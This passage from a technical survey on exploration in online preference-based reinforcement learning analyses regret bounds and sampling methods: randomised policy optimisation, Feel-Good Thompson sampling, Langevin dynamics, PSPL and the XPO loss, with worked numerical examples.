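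With high probability, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound grows with $d^{3/2}$, whereas Wu and Sun's leading term grows with $d^3$. For ten features, these factors differ by about 32 times. But the theorem covers only RPO's own rounds, not any exploration the oracle has to do.

A second version of RPO is for settings where only the final policy matters. It centres the noise at zero instead of at the estimated reward, so during training it does not use its estimate of which rewards are high. The size of the noise still depends on past data. After 100 informative comparisons along one feature and four along another, the noise in the second feature is about five times as large as in the first. The sampled rewards therefore favour policies that differ in the second feature, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other.

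After $T$ rounds, the learner averages all its estimates and calls the oracle to get a policy. This policy falls short of the best one by at most order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3/T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Regret during training may grow linearly. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes about $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, whereas P2R's bound has $\kappa^2$ in place of $\kappa$. For ten features, reward gaps of up to 10 and $\varepsilon = 1$, the two bounds are about 22 million and 490 billion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

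### Choosing comparisons in batches

RPO needs an annotator in every round and wastes comparisons on similar trajectories. A third algorithm, LRPO-OD, collects trajectories first and chooses which to compare later. It keeps drawing noisy rewards and collecting trajectory pairs, without asking annotators to judge them, until the determinant of $V_t$ would have grown by a factor of $1+C$ had every pair been judged. The determinant measures how much information the feature differences provide about all directions together.

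The algorithm then chooses pairs one at a time, each time taking the pair that increases the determinant most. This is a greedy form of D-optimal design, a standard method for planning experiments. The algorithm may choose the same pair several times, and it stops once the determinant reaches the value it would have if annotators judged every pair once. If a few pairs differ in many directions and the rest are near-duplicates, it stops early. Annotators can judge the chosen pairs in parallel, and the learner then refits the reward.

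Batching increases the regret bound only by a constant factor and uses few batches. With ten features, $C = 1$ and trajectory features of size at most 1, the theorem allows about 170 batches in a million rounds. It doesn't guarantee fewer comparisons in total, since the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues still applies in the worst case.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested all three algorithms on a simulated cart that must balance a pole, and generated preferences from the task's built-in reward. They ran 30 rounds with ten random seeds. The PPO algorithm served as the RL oracle and made 30 updates per round. In each round, five trajectories from each policy provided up to five comparisons. The baseline was PPO with the true reward.

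RPO and its two lazy versions performed about as well as the baseline. The lazy version with optimal design, LRPO-OD, performed best and needed significantly fewer comparisons than the other two. RPO used at most 150 comparisons, while the baseline used the true reward 4,915,200 times. These counts exaggerate the saving because each comparison covers two trajectories of 150 steps, and PPO still trains on the learned reward at every step.

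The experiment shows that the method can run, but it does not test the theory closely. PPO is not guaranteed to return a near-optimal policy. The noise scale depended only on the round number in the experiment, but in the theorem it also grows with $\kappa$ and the number of features. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues did not report a run without noise, so the results do not show how much the perturbation helped.

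They list several limits of their work. Calling an RL oracle in every round may be slow and require many interactions with the environment. An algorithm that explores once and can then plan for any reward would avoid this in theory, but practical methods such as PPO don't work that way. The guarantees for regret and for the final policy require separate versions of the algorithm, and both assume the Bradley-Terry model. The experiments cover only simple robotic control with synthetic feedback.

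### Perturbing the labels instead

Both algorithms for linear rewards add noise to the fitted parameter. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, one can get exactly the same effect by adding noise to the data and refitting. Suppose the labels $y_s$ have noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Add an independent draw $\zeta_s \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ to each label, draw a vector $\zeta_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$, and solve

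$$\tilde\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; \sum_s \big(\langle\theta,x_s\rangle - y_s - \zeta_s\big)^2 + \lambda\,\big\|\theta - \zeta_0/\sqrt{\lambda}\big\|^2.$$

With $V = \lambda I + \sum_s x_s x_s^\top$ and $\hat\theta$ the fit without added noise, the solution is

$$\tilde\theta = \hat\theta + V^{-1}\Big(\sum_s \zeta_s x_s + \sqrt{\lambda}\,\zeta_0\Big).$$

The sum in brackets is Gaussian with covariance $\sigma^2 V$, so $\tilde\theta - \hat\theta$ is Gaussian with covariance $\sigma^2 V^{-1} V V^{-1} = \sigma^2 V^{-1}$, the same distribution as noise added directly to the parameter. For example, if 25 independent measurements of a reward gap each have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.2. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each measurement and averaging again shifts the estimate by a random amount whose standard deviation is also 0.2.

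The vector $\zeta_0$ matters most where there are no data. If every past comparison was between A and B, noise in those labels changes only the fitted gap between A and B. It doesn't change the estimate in a direction where only C differs, so without $\zeta_0$ the learner would never try C by chance.

For comparisons, the equivalence is only approximate because the labels are wins and losses and the model is fit with a logistic loss. The approximation improves with more data because the fit then responds almost linearly to small changes in the labels.

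Refitting to noisy labels needs only a regression solver, so it is easy to try on a neural network, and reward ensembles are a related practical method. But the derivation does not apply to networks, because a network's fit is not a linear function of its labels. A large network may reproduce the noise in every training label and still give nearly the same reward to C, a response the learner needs to explore, in every refit. The rewards would then vary most where the learner already has data and least where it needs to explore. Adding noise to the weights has a similar problem, since the same change in a weight can greatly alter one response's reward and barely affect another's.

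The optimism argument fails for a separate reason. It needs the best achievable reward to be convex in the parameters, which is true of linear rewards but not of networks. Three ReLU units can make the reward of C depend on a single weight $\theta$ as

$$f_\theta(C) = \max\big(0,\; 1 - 100\,|\theta - 0.5|\big),$$

which is a narrow spike at 0.5. Suppose the true weight is 0.5, the estimate is 0 and the confidence interval is −1 to 1. A draw from a standard normal distribution gives C at least half its true reward only 0.35% of the time, and a narrower spike makes this as rare as one likes. More noise doesn't fix this, because most of the additional draws land beyond the spike, where C looks worthless again.

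## Posterior sampling and its approximation by Langevin dynamics

Wu and Sun's algorithm for nonlinear rewards samples from a posterior over the whole function class, and they leave this sampling to an oracle. A common way to approximate it is Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise.

With a prior $p_0$ over the class, the posterior under the Bradley-Terry model is

$$p(f \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; p_0(f) \prod_{s<t} \sigma\big(f(x_s,a_s^+) - f(x_s,a_s^-)\big).$$

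For a duel, the learner can draw two functions independently and play the best action under each. In the three-response example, with equal prior weight on $f_1$ and $f_2$, the first duel compares A with C with probability 50%. Each win for C multiplies the odds of $f_2$ by about 6, and each loss divides them by about 3. After C wins three of four duels, the odds are about 70 to 1 and the learner picks C nearly every time.

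### Why plain sampling can under-explore

Posterior sampling explores slowly when the prior gives the true function very little weight. Suppose the class contains a million functions with equal prior weights. They all give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. The true function gives C a reward of 2, and all the others give it −1. (The others differ only on prompts that never appear.)

An optimistic learner tries C immediately. A posterior sampler samples the true function once in a million draws, so it almost always compares A with itself, which doesn't change the weights. With two draws per round, it first tries C after about 500,000 rounds and loses 1 unit of reward in each of them. This is consistent with the Bayesian regret bounds, because only one in a million problems drawn from this prior has such a true function.

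*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (Anand and Liaw, 2025) cites a lower bound showing that, for linear rewards, the extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$ in plain Thompson sampling's regret, compared with that of optimistic algorithms, is unavoidable in the worst case.

### Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for duels

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) fixes this for numerical rewards by giving extra posterior weight to functions that predict high rewards. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, adapt the idea to comparisons. Their algorithm, FGTS.CDB, draws two parameters from slightly different distributions. The first is

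$$p^1(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p_0(\theta) \prod_{s<t} \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_s,a_s^+) - r_\theta(x_s,a_s^-)\big)^{\eta}\, \exp\Big(\mu\big[\max_{a} r_\theta(x_s,a) - r_\theta(x_s,b_s)\big]\Big),$$

where $b_s$ is the action that the second draw chose in round $s$. The second distribution has $a_s$ in place of $b_s$. The learner plays the best action under each draw. With $\eta = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, this is plain posterior sampling. The theorem for linear rewards uses $\eta = 1/4$, so each comparison counts for a quarter of its usual evidence, and $\mu$ of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

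In the example with a million functions, every duel of A against itself now multiplies the odds of the true function by $e^\mu$, because that function predicts that C would have beaten A by 1 unit. For a million rounds, the version of the theorem for general classes gives a weight of $\mu \approx 0.00006$, and the learner first tries C after about 59,000 rounds instead of 500,000. A weight of 0.01 would reduce this to about 850 rounds. But if C were actually bad, the learner would keep trying it about once every 20 rounds with that weight, compared with once every 3,600 rounds with the smaller one.

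The opponent's action appears in the bonus because of how the regret splits up. Let $\theta$ be the first draw, $a$ its best action and $b$ the other action. Then

$$r^*(a^*) - r^*(a) = \underbrace{\big[r_\theta(a) - r_\theta(b)\big] - \big[r^*(a) - r^*(b)\big]}_{\text{estimation error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\Big(\big[\max_{a'} r_\theta(a') - r_\theta(b)\big] - \big[r^*(a^*) - r^*(b)\big]\Big)}_{\text{optimism}}.$$

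The estimation error concerns the reward gap between the two actions played, which a comparison measures. The optimism term depends only on $\theta$ and $b$, which are independent given the past data because $b$ comes from the other draw. The proof can therefore treat $\theta$ as a fresh draw from the posterior, unrelated to the actions played. The bonus makes draws with low optimism rare.

For rewards that are linear in $d$ features and lie between $-B$ and $B$, the expected regret is at most $10e^B d\sqrt{T}$ times a logarithmic factor. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $d\sqrt{T}$, so the dependence on $d$ and $T$ is nearly optimal. The factor $e^B$, which reflects the flat parts of the curve, is about $\sqrt{\kappa}$. The bound for RPO depends on $\kappa$ in the same way but grows with $d^{3/2}$ instead of $d$.

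The constants in the regret bound are large. With ten features, rewards between −1 and 1 and a uniform prior, the bound for a million rounds is about 3.8 million, which is more than the maximum possible regret of 2 million.

For a general finite class with a uniform prior, the regret is of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{dc}\cdot T\log|\mathcal{F}|}$, ignoring the dependence on $B$. The decoupling coefficient $\mathrm{dc}$ measures how much harder it is to predict the reward gap between actions when they are chosen using the sampled function than when they are chosen independently of it. It is $d$ for linear rewards and at most $K(K-1)/2$ for $K$ actions.

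The theorem assumes exact draws from the posterior, and the bonus makes them harder to compute. Evaluating the posterior at even one $\theta$ requires finding the best action for every past context. This is easy with 32 actions but not when the actions are all possible responses to a prompt.

### Posterior sampling for multi-step tasks

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, sample action-value functions, which give the total future reward after each action, whereas Wu and Sun sample rewards and transitions separately. In each round, the learner draws an action-value function $f$ from the posterior, follows the policy that takes the best action under $f$, and compares the resulting trajectory with one from the previous round's policy.

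To compute how likely the comparisons are under $f$, the learner needs the rewards that $f$ implies. The implied reward at a step is the value at that step minus the expected value at the next one, so the learner must know or estimate the transitions. For simplicity, the analysis assumes that it knows them.

The regret is of order $H\kappa\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{BE}}\,T\log\mathcal{N}}$, where $d_{\mathrm{BE}}$ is the Bellman-eluder dimension and $\mathcal{N}$ is a measure of class size similar to the covering number. Feng and Fu give $\kappa$ as 2 for the logistic curve, but under their definition it is about 22,000 for ten-step tasks with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step.

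Both $d_{\mathrm{BE}}$ and $\mathcal{N}$ refer to an enlarged class that contains every posterior the algorithm might produce. For linear functions, the enlarged class is still linear. For a finite class, $T$ comparisons can have $2^T$ different outcomes, each with its own posterior, so $\log\mathcal{N}$ can be as large as $T\log 2$. In that case, the regret bound grows linearly with $T$. Feng and Fu acknowledge this and suggest rounding the functions to a fixed precision, but they leave open which classes remain tractable after the enlargement.

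They call the posterior the bottleneck of their algorithm, but give no method for sampling from it and report no experiments. Their result therefore establishes only how many comparisons are enough if posterior samples are already available.

### Langevin dynamics

Write $U(\theta)$ for the negative logarithm of the posterior density. Langevin dynamics repeats the update

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \delta\,\nabla U(\theta_k) + \sqrt{2\delta}\;\xi_k,$$

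where $\delta$ is the step size and $\xi_k$ is a fresh standard normal vector. The gradient moves the parameter towards plausible values, and the noise stops it from settling at the most plausible one. The posterior's constant of proportionality, which would require a sum over the whole class, disappears from the gradient.

In the limit of tiny steps, the long-run distribution of $\theta_k$ is exactly the posterior. For larger steps, a one-dimensional normal posterior with mean 0 and variance $v$ shows the error. Here $\nabla U(\theta) = \theta/v$, so each step multiplies the parameter by $1-\delta/v$ and adds noise of variance $2\delta$. The long-run variance $s$ must therefore satisfy

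$$s = (1-\delta/v)^2 s + 2\delta, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s = \frac{v}{1-\delta/(2v)}.$$

| Step size | Error in the variance | Steps to forget 99% of the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| $v/2$ | 33% too large | 7 |
| $v/10$ | 5% too large | 44 |
| $v/100$ | 0.5% too large | 459 |

At $\delta = 2v$ or above, the distribution of the parameter does not converge. A learner therefore has to reduce the step size as more data narrow the posterior.

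With several features, the step size must be small enough for the direction in which the posterior is narrowest. If the variance is 25 times as large in one direction as in another, a step size of half the smaller variance reduces the starting point's influence below 1% in 7 steps along the narrow direction but takes 228 steps along the wide one. Preconditioning, which rescales the parameters to give all directions similar variances, removes this difference for a normal posterior.

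### How many steps are enough

A posterior is log-concave if $U$ is convex. Under a Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards and a normal prior, the plain posterior is log-concave, and a short argument bounds the number of Langevin steps needed.

Suppose the curvature of $U$ lies between $m$ and $M$ in every direction, with $m > 0$. If two copies of the process start at different points and use the same noise, each step with $\delta \le 1/M$ multiplies the distance between them by at most $1-\delta m$. The starting point therefore has little effect after about $1/(\delta m)$ steps, up to a logarithmic factor.

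The finite step size adds an error. In continuous time, the process moves by about $\sqrt{2\delta d}$ during one step, so its gradient changes by up to $M\sqrt{2\delta d}$, and ignoring this change causes an error of about $\delta M\sqrt{2\delta d}$ per step. Because earlier errors shrink too, they add up to at most about $(M/m)\sqrt{2\delta d}$. To keep the total below $\varepsilon/\sqrt{m}$, where $1/\sqrt{m}$ is an upper limit on the posterior's standard deviation in any direction, it is enough to take about

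$$\frac{2d}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\frac{M}{m}\Big)^2 \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. For ten features, a curvature ratio of 25 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about three million. The table suggests that many fewer are enough for a normal posterior, but the number is at least polynomial in $d$.

The Feel-Good bonus can break log-concavity even for linear rewards. Suppose there is a single feature, equal to 1 for one action and −1 for the other. The best reward is then $|\theta|$, so the bonus moves probability away from zero in both directions and can create two peaks. This is a minor problem when the bonus is small and the data are informative, but the step count above no longer applies.

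### Gradients from small batches

Each full gradient uses every past comparison. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics estimates the gradient from a random batch, which reduces the computation per step but adds noise that the update doesn't account for.

Suppose the learner estimates a mean from $n = 10{,}000$ measurements with variance 1, so that $v = 1/n$. With a step size of $v/10$ and batches of 100, the batch noise has five times the variance of the deliberate noise, and the samples have more than six times the correct variance. Reducing the step size to $v/500$ reduces the error in the variance to about 10%, but the learner then needs about 2,300 steps to remove 99% of the starting point's influence. Those steps process 230,000 measurements, counting repeats, which is only about half fewer than the 440,000 processed by the 44 full-gradient steps in the table.

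### Why network posteriors lack such bounds

The argument for log-concave posteriors relies on two copies of the process moving closer together. A neural network's posterior generally has many peaks. Between two of these peaks, $U$ has a ridge where it curves downwards, so copies on opposite sides of the ridge move apart.

Some of these peaks differ only in the order of the network's hidden units, which changes the weights but not the function, so sampling one of them is as good as sampling all of them. Other peaks correspond to functions that fit the data equally well but make different predictions. One function might give C a high reward, while another might give it a low one.

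Suppose the log-likelihood between two such peaks is lower by 0.1 per comparison. After 200 comparisons, the density there is lower by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, and the time to cross grows in roughly the same proportion. If the chain starts at the peak where C looks bad, the algorithm will almost never try C, although an exact sampler would draw from the other peak half the time. Since algorithms usually start each round's chain from the previous round's sample, the mistake can persist for the whole run.

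Flat regions cause a similar problem. In the earlier example, the reward of C is a narrow spike in one weight, so its gradient is exactly zero outside the spike and cannot guide the sampler towards it.

Log-concavity isn't necessary. *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (2024) claims sublinear regret for Langevin posterior sampling in reinforcement learning under isoperimetry, a condition that rules out narrow bottlenecks between regions of high probability, such as the one between two well-separated peaks.

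### What sampling error does to regret

If a sampler picks the wrong one of two responses with probability 1% in every round, the expected loss over a million rounds is 10,000 times the reward gap, however accurate the posterior becomes. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) prove theorems about this effect for bandits with numerical rewards in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*. They measure the sampling error by the $\alpha$-divergence, a family of distances between distributions that includes both directions of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

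For $\alpha > 0$, a sampler can stay within any constant error bound, however small, and still pick the worse arm with constant probability in every round, so over-exploration makes regret linear. For $\alpha < 1$, a sampler with small error can fail to ever try the best arm if the prior gives that arm little chance of being best and the other arm provides no information about which is better. The posterior then stops changing, so the error stays small while regret grows linearly.

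Phan and colleagues illustrate both cases with two arms whose average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5 and a prior that favours the worse one. They drew samples with a standard deviation either 4.5 times or 0.3 times the correct value. In 1,000 simulations of 100 rounds each, both changes increased the regret. The learner with too little variance mostly stayed with the worse arm.

For $\alpha \le 0$, occasional random exploration restores sublinear regret under standard assumptions on the rewards and the prior, even if the sampling error is a large constant. The exploration probability must fall to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite. A probability of $1/t$ in round $t$ meets both conditions and results in only about 14 random choices in a million rounds. For $\alpha > 0$, occasional random exploration does not restore sublinear regret.

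These theorems show that a constant error can cause linear regret, but it does not always do so. If a Langevin sampler's step size is half the posterior variance, the variance of its samples is always a third too large. Its error in Kullback-Leibler divergence is therefore constant, but its samples still concentrate as the posterior narrows. In the earlier example, where A is estimated to be 0.3 better than B with a standard deviation of 0.2, the inflated variance makes the learner pick B about once in 10 rounds instead of once in 15.

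Some Langevin-based algorithms provably match the regret rates of exact sampling. In *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (2020), Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues get logarithmic regret for bandits with a fixed set of arms, with computation that does not grow with the number of rounds. They combine bounds on the sampler's error and on how fast the posterior concentrates, and use them to set the sampler's parameters. *Langevin Monte Carlo for Contextual Bandits* (2022) matches the best regret bound for Thompson sampling with linear rewards. It leaves to future work both neural networks and generalised linear models, which include the Bradley-Terry model.

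### Samplers in practice

Anand and Liaw compared Langevin dynamics with two more elaborate samplers, with and without a Feel-Good bonus. Metropolis-adjusted Langevin dynamics accepts or rejects each proposed step at random to remove the step-size error. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also gives the parameter a velocity, which lets it travel further between samples. All the tests use numerical rewards, so they are only indirectly relevant to duels.

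The table shows total regret over 10,000 rounds, averaged over ten random seeds, with a bonus weight of 0.5. Both problems have 20 parameters. The linear one has five actions and the logistic one has 50.

| Sampler | Linear, no bonus | Linear, bonus | Logistic, no bonus | Logistic, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin | 63 | 213 | 203 | 185 |
| Metropolis-adjusted Langevin | 61 | 220 | 194 | 213 |
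| Hamiltonian | 241 | 263 | 450 | 462 |

According to the abstract, the Feel-Good version generally outperforms plain sampling in both settings, but here the bonus helped only one sampler on one problem, by less than the variation between seeds. A smaller weight on the bonus did better in the linear problem, where a weight of 0.1 reduced the regret of Langevin sampling from 63 to 51, while a weight of 1 increased it to 613.

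Low regret is also weak evidence of accurate sampling. Thompson sampling with exact draws from a normal distribution had a regret of 115 in the linear problem, nearly twice that of the Langevin approximation. Greater complexity didn't reliably reduce regret. A version with variance-reduced batch gradients had a regret of 73 with 20 parameters and about 19,000 with 40.

For neural networks, Anand and Liaw tested only Langevin dynamics because the other samplers required too much computation. Across six datasets with five seeds each, the bonus increased average regret on four and slightly reduced it on two. On the MNIST digits, it increased regret from about 1,700 to 2,900. A simple network that occasionally picked a random action beat plain Langevin sampling on three of the six datasets.

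Li and colleagues tested FGTS.CDB on simulated duels with 32 actions, 2,500 rounds and 5, 10 or 15 features, using the Langevin update to draw the parameters. FGTS.CDB had much lower regret than MaxInP, MaxPairUCB and CoLSTIM, three algorithms that use confidence bounds, even though each of the three used the best of four settings for its exploration parameter. FGTS.CDB also did well without the bonus, but these problems may be too easy to reveal the worst-case weakness of plain sampling.

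The step size in this experiment started at 0.005 and fell by 1% after each round. By round 2,000, it was about $10^{-11}$, so the noise from even 10,000 steps would move each parameter by only about 0.0004. Because the sampler barely moved in the last rounds, the low regret there can't come from fresh posterior draws.

### Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025; presented at AISTATS 2026) combines posterior sampling with an existing dataset of comparisons. Its algorithm, PSPL, is designed for low simple regret, which measures how far the final policy falls short of the optimal one and excludes regret during training.

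PSPL assumes that the rater who produced the dataset acts on a noisy version of the true reward parameter, with noise of standard deviation $1/\lambda$ in each feature, and chooses between trajectories with decisiveness $\beta$, where $\beta = 0$ means random answers. The algorithm first updates its priors for the rewards and transitions with the dataset. In each of $K$ episodes, it then draws two reward-and-transition pairs, computes the best policy for each, and requests a comparison of one trajectory from each policy. Finally, it returns the best policy for the most probable rewards and transitions. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) already drew two policies per round in this way.

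For $S$ states, $A$ actions and a fixed dataset, the simple regret of PSPL is of order $\sqrt{S^2AH^3/K}$ with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. With ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, getting within 1 unit of the best total reward takes about 200,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The theorem also gives a bound that shrinks exponentially with the size $N$ of the dataset, but this part is doubtful. The formula depends on $N$, the quality of the rater and the smallest reward gap between two compared trajectories, and has no term for how well the dataset covers the states. A hundred comparisons of the same two trajectories can't reveal the best action in a state that neither trajectory visits, so the result must need some condition on coverage. The printed bound on the rater's error rate also falls as the rater knows less about the reward, when it should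 rise.

The theorem assumes exact posterior samples, which Agnihotri and colleagues say are difficult to compute in practice. The version they ran instead uses bootstrapping, a form of randomised refitting related to the ensembles and epistemic networks that others use for the same purpose. Twice per episode, it keeps each new comparison with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6, adds random draws from the prior, and finds the best-fitting parameters. It then treats the two fits as posterior samples.

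These fits vary less than real posterior draws. When there are many comparisons and the model is correct, keeping each comparison with probability $q$ gives fits whose variance is about $(1-q)/q$ times the posterior variance. This ratio is one third for $q = 0.75$ and two thirds for $q = 0.6$, and only $q = 0.5$ would match the posterior. The practical version therefore explores less than the algorithm in the theorem, and the main text gives no regret bound for the practical version.

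In simulations of RiverSwim, a small exploration task, and MountainCar, a standard control problem, the practical version of PSPL had lower regret than Dueling Posterior Sampling and an optimistic algorithm called LPbRL. The comparison with LPbRL is uneven because PSPL started with 1,000 offline comparisons and LPbRL had none. Dueling Posterior Sampling is the fairer baseline because it also used the offline data to initialise its models. PSPL also produced images with higher reward scores than Dueling Posterior Sampling in a test based on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 human comparisons of generated images.

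## Putting the exploration bonus into the training loss

Random noise and posterior sampling both add a step that language model training doesn't normally include, and neither has a guarantee for general neural networks. Xie and colleagues' algorithm, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), instead adds one term to the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which people already minimise by gradient descent. This term makes the policy optimistic without a separate search through a confidence set.

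### From rewards to log-ratios

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. The derivation starts from the closed form of the optimal policy for a reward function $r$, now with its constant of proportionality written out:

$$\pi_r(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,a)/\beta\big)}{Z_r(x)}, \qquad Z_r(x) = \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a' \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,a')/\beta\big).$$

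Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_r(x).$$

The learner never has to compute $Z_r(x)$, because it is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels in the gap between two rewards. If we substitute that gap into the Bradley-Terry likelihood, only the policy is left:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i^- \mid x_i)} \right).$$

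Every policy therefore has an implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and DPO finds the policy whose implied rewards make the comparisons most likely. This single minimisation does the work of both a likelihood oracle and an RL oracle. The loss takes little compute to evaluate because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens.

A small $\beta$ makes the policy very sensitive to rewards. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 1 between two responses changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

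### The XPO loss

In each round, XPO draws a response $\tau_t$ from the current policy and another, $\tilde\tau_t$, from the reference policy, and asks which is better. It then computes the next policy:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \Big\{ \alpha \sum_{i \le t} \log \pi(\tilde\tau_i) + L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) \Big\}.$$

Here $\Pi$ is the class of policies, and $L_{\text{DPO}}$ is computed on all comparisons so far. The added term lowers the probability of responses that came from the reference policy, whether they won or lost the comparison. At the end, XPO returns the best of its policies, which one can choose using validation data.

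To see why this is optimism, let $V_r(x) = \beta\log Z_r(x)$. This is the highest value of the KL-regularised objective that any policy could reach on prompt $x$ if $r$ were the true reward. Averaging the formula for $r(x,a)$ over reference responses gives

$$V_r(x) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,a)\big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right].$$

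The left side is the improvement over the reference policy's average reward that is possible under $r$. Lowering the average log-probability of reference responses therefore favours reward functions that allow the most improvement. PbOP searches for such functions inside a confidence set, whereas XPO combines optimism and fit in one loss, where $\alpha$ sets the trade-off between them.

The proof splits the shortfall of $\pi_t$ in a similar way to the proofs for random noise. With $\hat r_t$ for its implied reward and $\pi^*$ for the optimal policy, the shortfall is exactly

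$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_t(b) - \log\pi^*(b)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_t,\,b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(\hat r_t(a)-\hat r_t(b)\big) - \big(r^*(a)-r^*(b)\big)\Big].$$

The added term keeps the first part small. The second part is the error in the predicted reward gap between a response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, which is the kind of pair XPO compares.

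### An example with three responses

Give the responses A, B and C from the earlier example reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and let $\beta = 0.1$. Both candidate functions give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, while C gets −1 under $f_1$ and 2 under $f_2$. The optimal policies are:

| Response | Reference policy | Optimal under $f_1$ | Optimal under $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | over 99.99% | 0.4% |
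| B | 9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| C | 1% | under 0.01% | 99.6% |

Suppose these two policies make up the whole class and the data contain only duels between A and B. The policies have the same DPO loss because both imply that A's reward is 1 higher than B's. For each reference response in the data, whether A or B, the added term makes the $f_2$ policy's loss $5.5\alpha$ lower than the other policy's, so XPO switches to the $f_2$ policy and tries C.

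If $f_2$ is true, C wins 73% of its duels with A and the learner has found the best response. If $f_1$ is true, C loses 88% of them. In that case, each round raises the DPO loss of the $f_2$ policy by about 0.8 relative to that of the $f_1$ policy, while the bonus lowers it by about $5.2\alpha$ on average. XPO therefore returns to A as long as $\alpha$ is below about 0.16.

The added term favours rare responses only because rewards are bounded. The average log-probability of reference responses is highest when the policy equals the reference policy, and any change to the policy lowers it, even a shift towards A. For example, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001 lowers the average from −0.36 to −0.50. Suppose one response has a reward 1 higher than the other two. The optimal policy then lowers the average by 0.9 if that response is A, by 6.7 if it is B and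 by 5.3 if it is C. The reference policy already gives A most of the time, so a high reward for A leaves little room for improvement.

### Coverability and the guarantee

The number of comparisons that XPO needs depends on coverability. For one prompt, this is

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi) = \inf_{\mu}\; \sup_{\tau}\; \sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\; \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)},$$

where $\mu$ can be any distribution over responses. If coverability is 5, some distribution gives every response at least a fifth of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. The learner doesn't need to know this distribution. A class of two policies has coverability of at most 2, since $\mu$ can be their average. A class with $n$ policies that each always give a different response has coverability $n$.

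Coverability can be much smaller than the same ratio with the reference policy in place of $\mu$. In the example, coverability is about 2, while the $f_2$ policy gives C about 100 times the probability that the reference policy does.

Xie and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the returned policy falls short of the best KL-regularised value by at most order

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}},$$

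where rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The bound has no factor that is exponential in $1/\beta$, which Online DPO cannot avoid in the worst case. A more general version replaces coverability with a measure that also covers tabular and linear MDPs.

The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the optimal KL-regularised policy. A later section covers what happens to DPO when it doesn't. The theorem also requires $|\log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau))| \le V_{\max}/\beta$ for every policy and response. Some limit of this kind is necessary. Without one, a policy in the example could move all its probability to C while keeping the ratio of A to B fixed, which would leave the DPO loss unchanged and send the added term to minus infinity.

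A third condition is that transitions are deterministic, as they are in text generation. If chance affects what happens after an action, the log-ratio of a trajectory no longer equals its reward minus a constant.

The most demanding assumption is that the learner minimises the loss exactly. Take policies of the form $\pi_\theta(a) \propto \exp(\langle\phi(a),\theta\rangle/\beta)$. The DPO loss is convex in $\theta$, but

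$$-\log\pi_\theta(a) = \log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\langle\phi(a'),\theta\rangle/\beta\big) - \langle\phi(a),\theta\rangle/\beta$$

is convex too, and XPO has to make it large. This is convex maximisation, the problem that already makes optimistic planning hard for linear rewards. Xie and colleagues note that for large $\beta$ the whole loss becomes convex, while as $\beta$ goes to zero, with a suitable $\alpha$, it approaches the standard optimistic objective, which is intractable in general. XPO is therefore likely to be hardest to optimise when $\beta$ is small, which is also when deliberate exploration matters most. Its advantage over PbOP is that the loss is differentiable, so people can at least run gradient descent on it. A later section asks whether gradient descent finds the minimiser.

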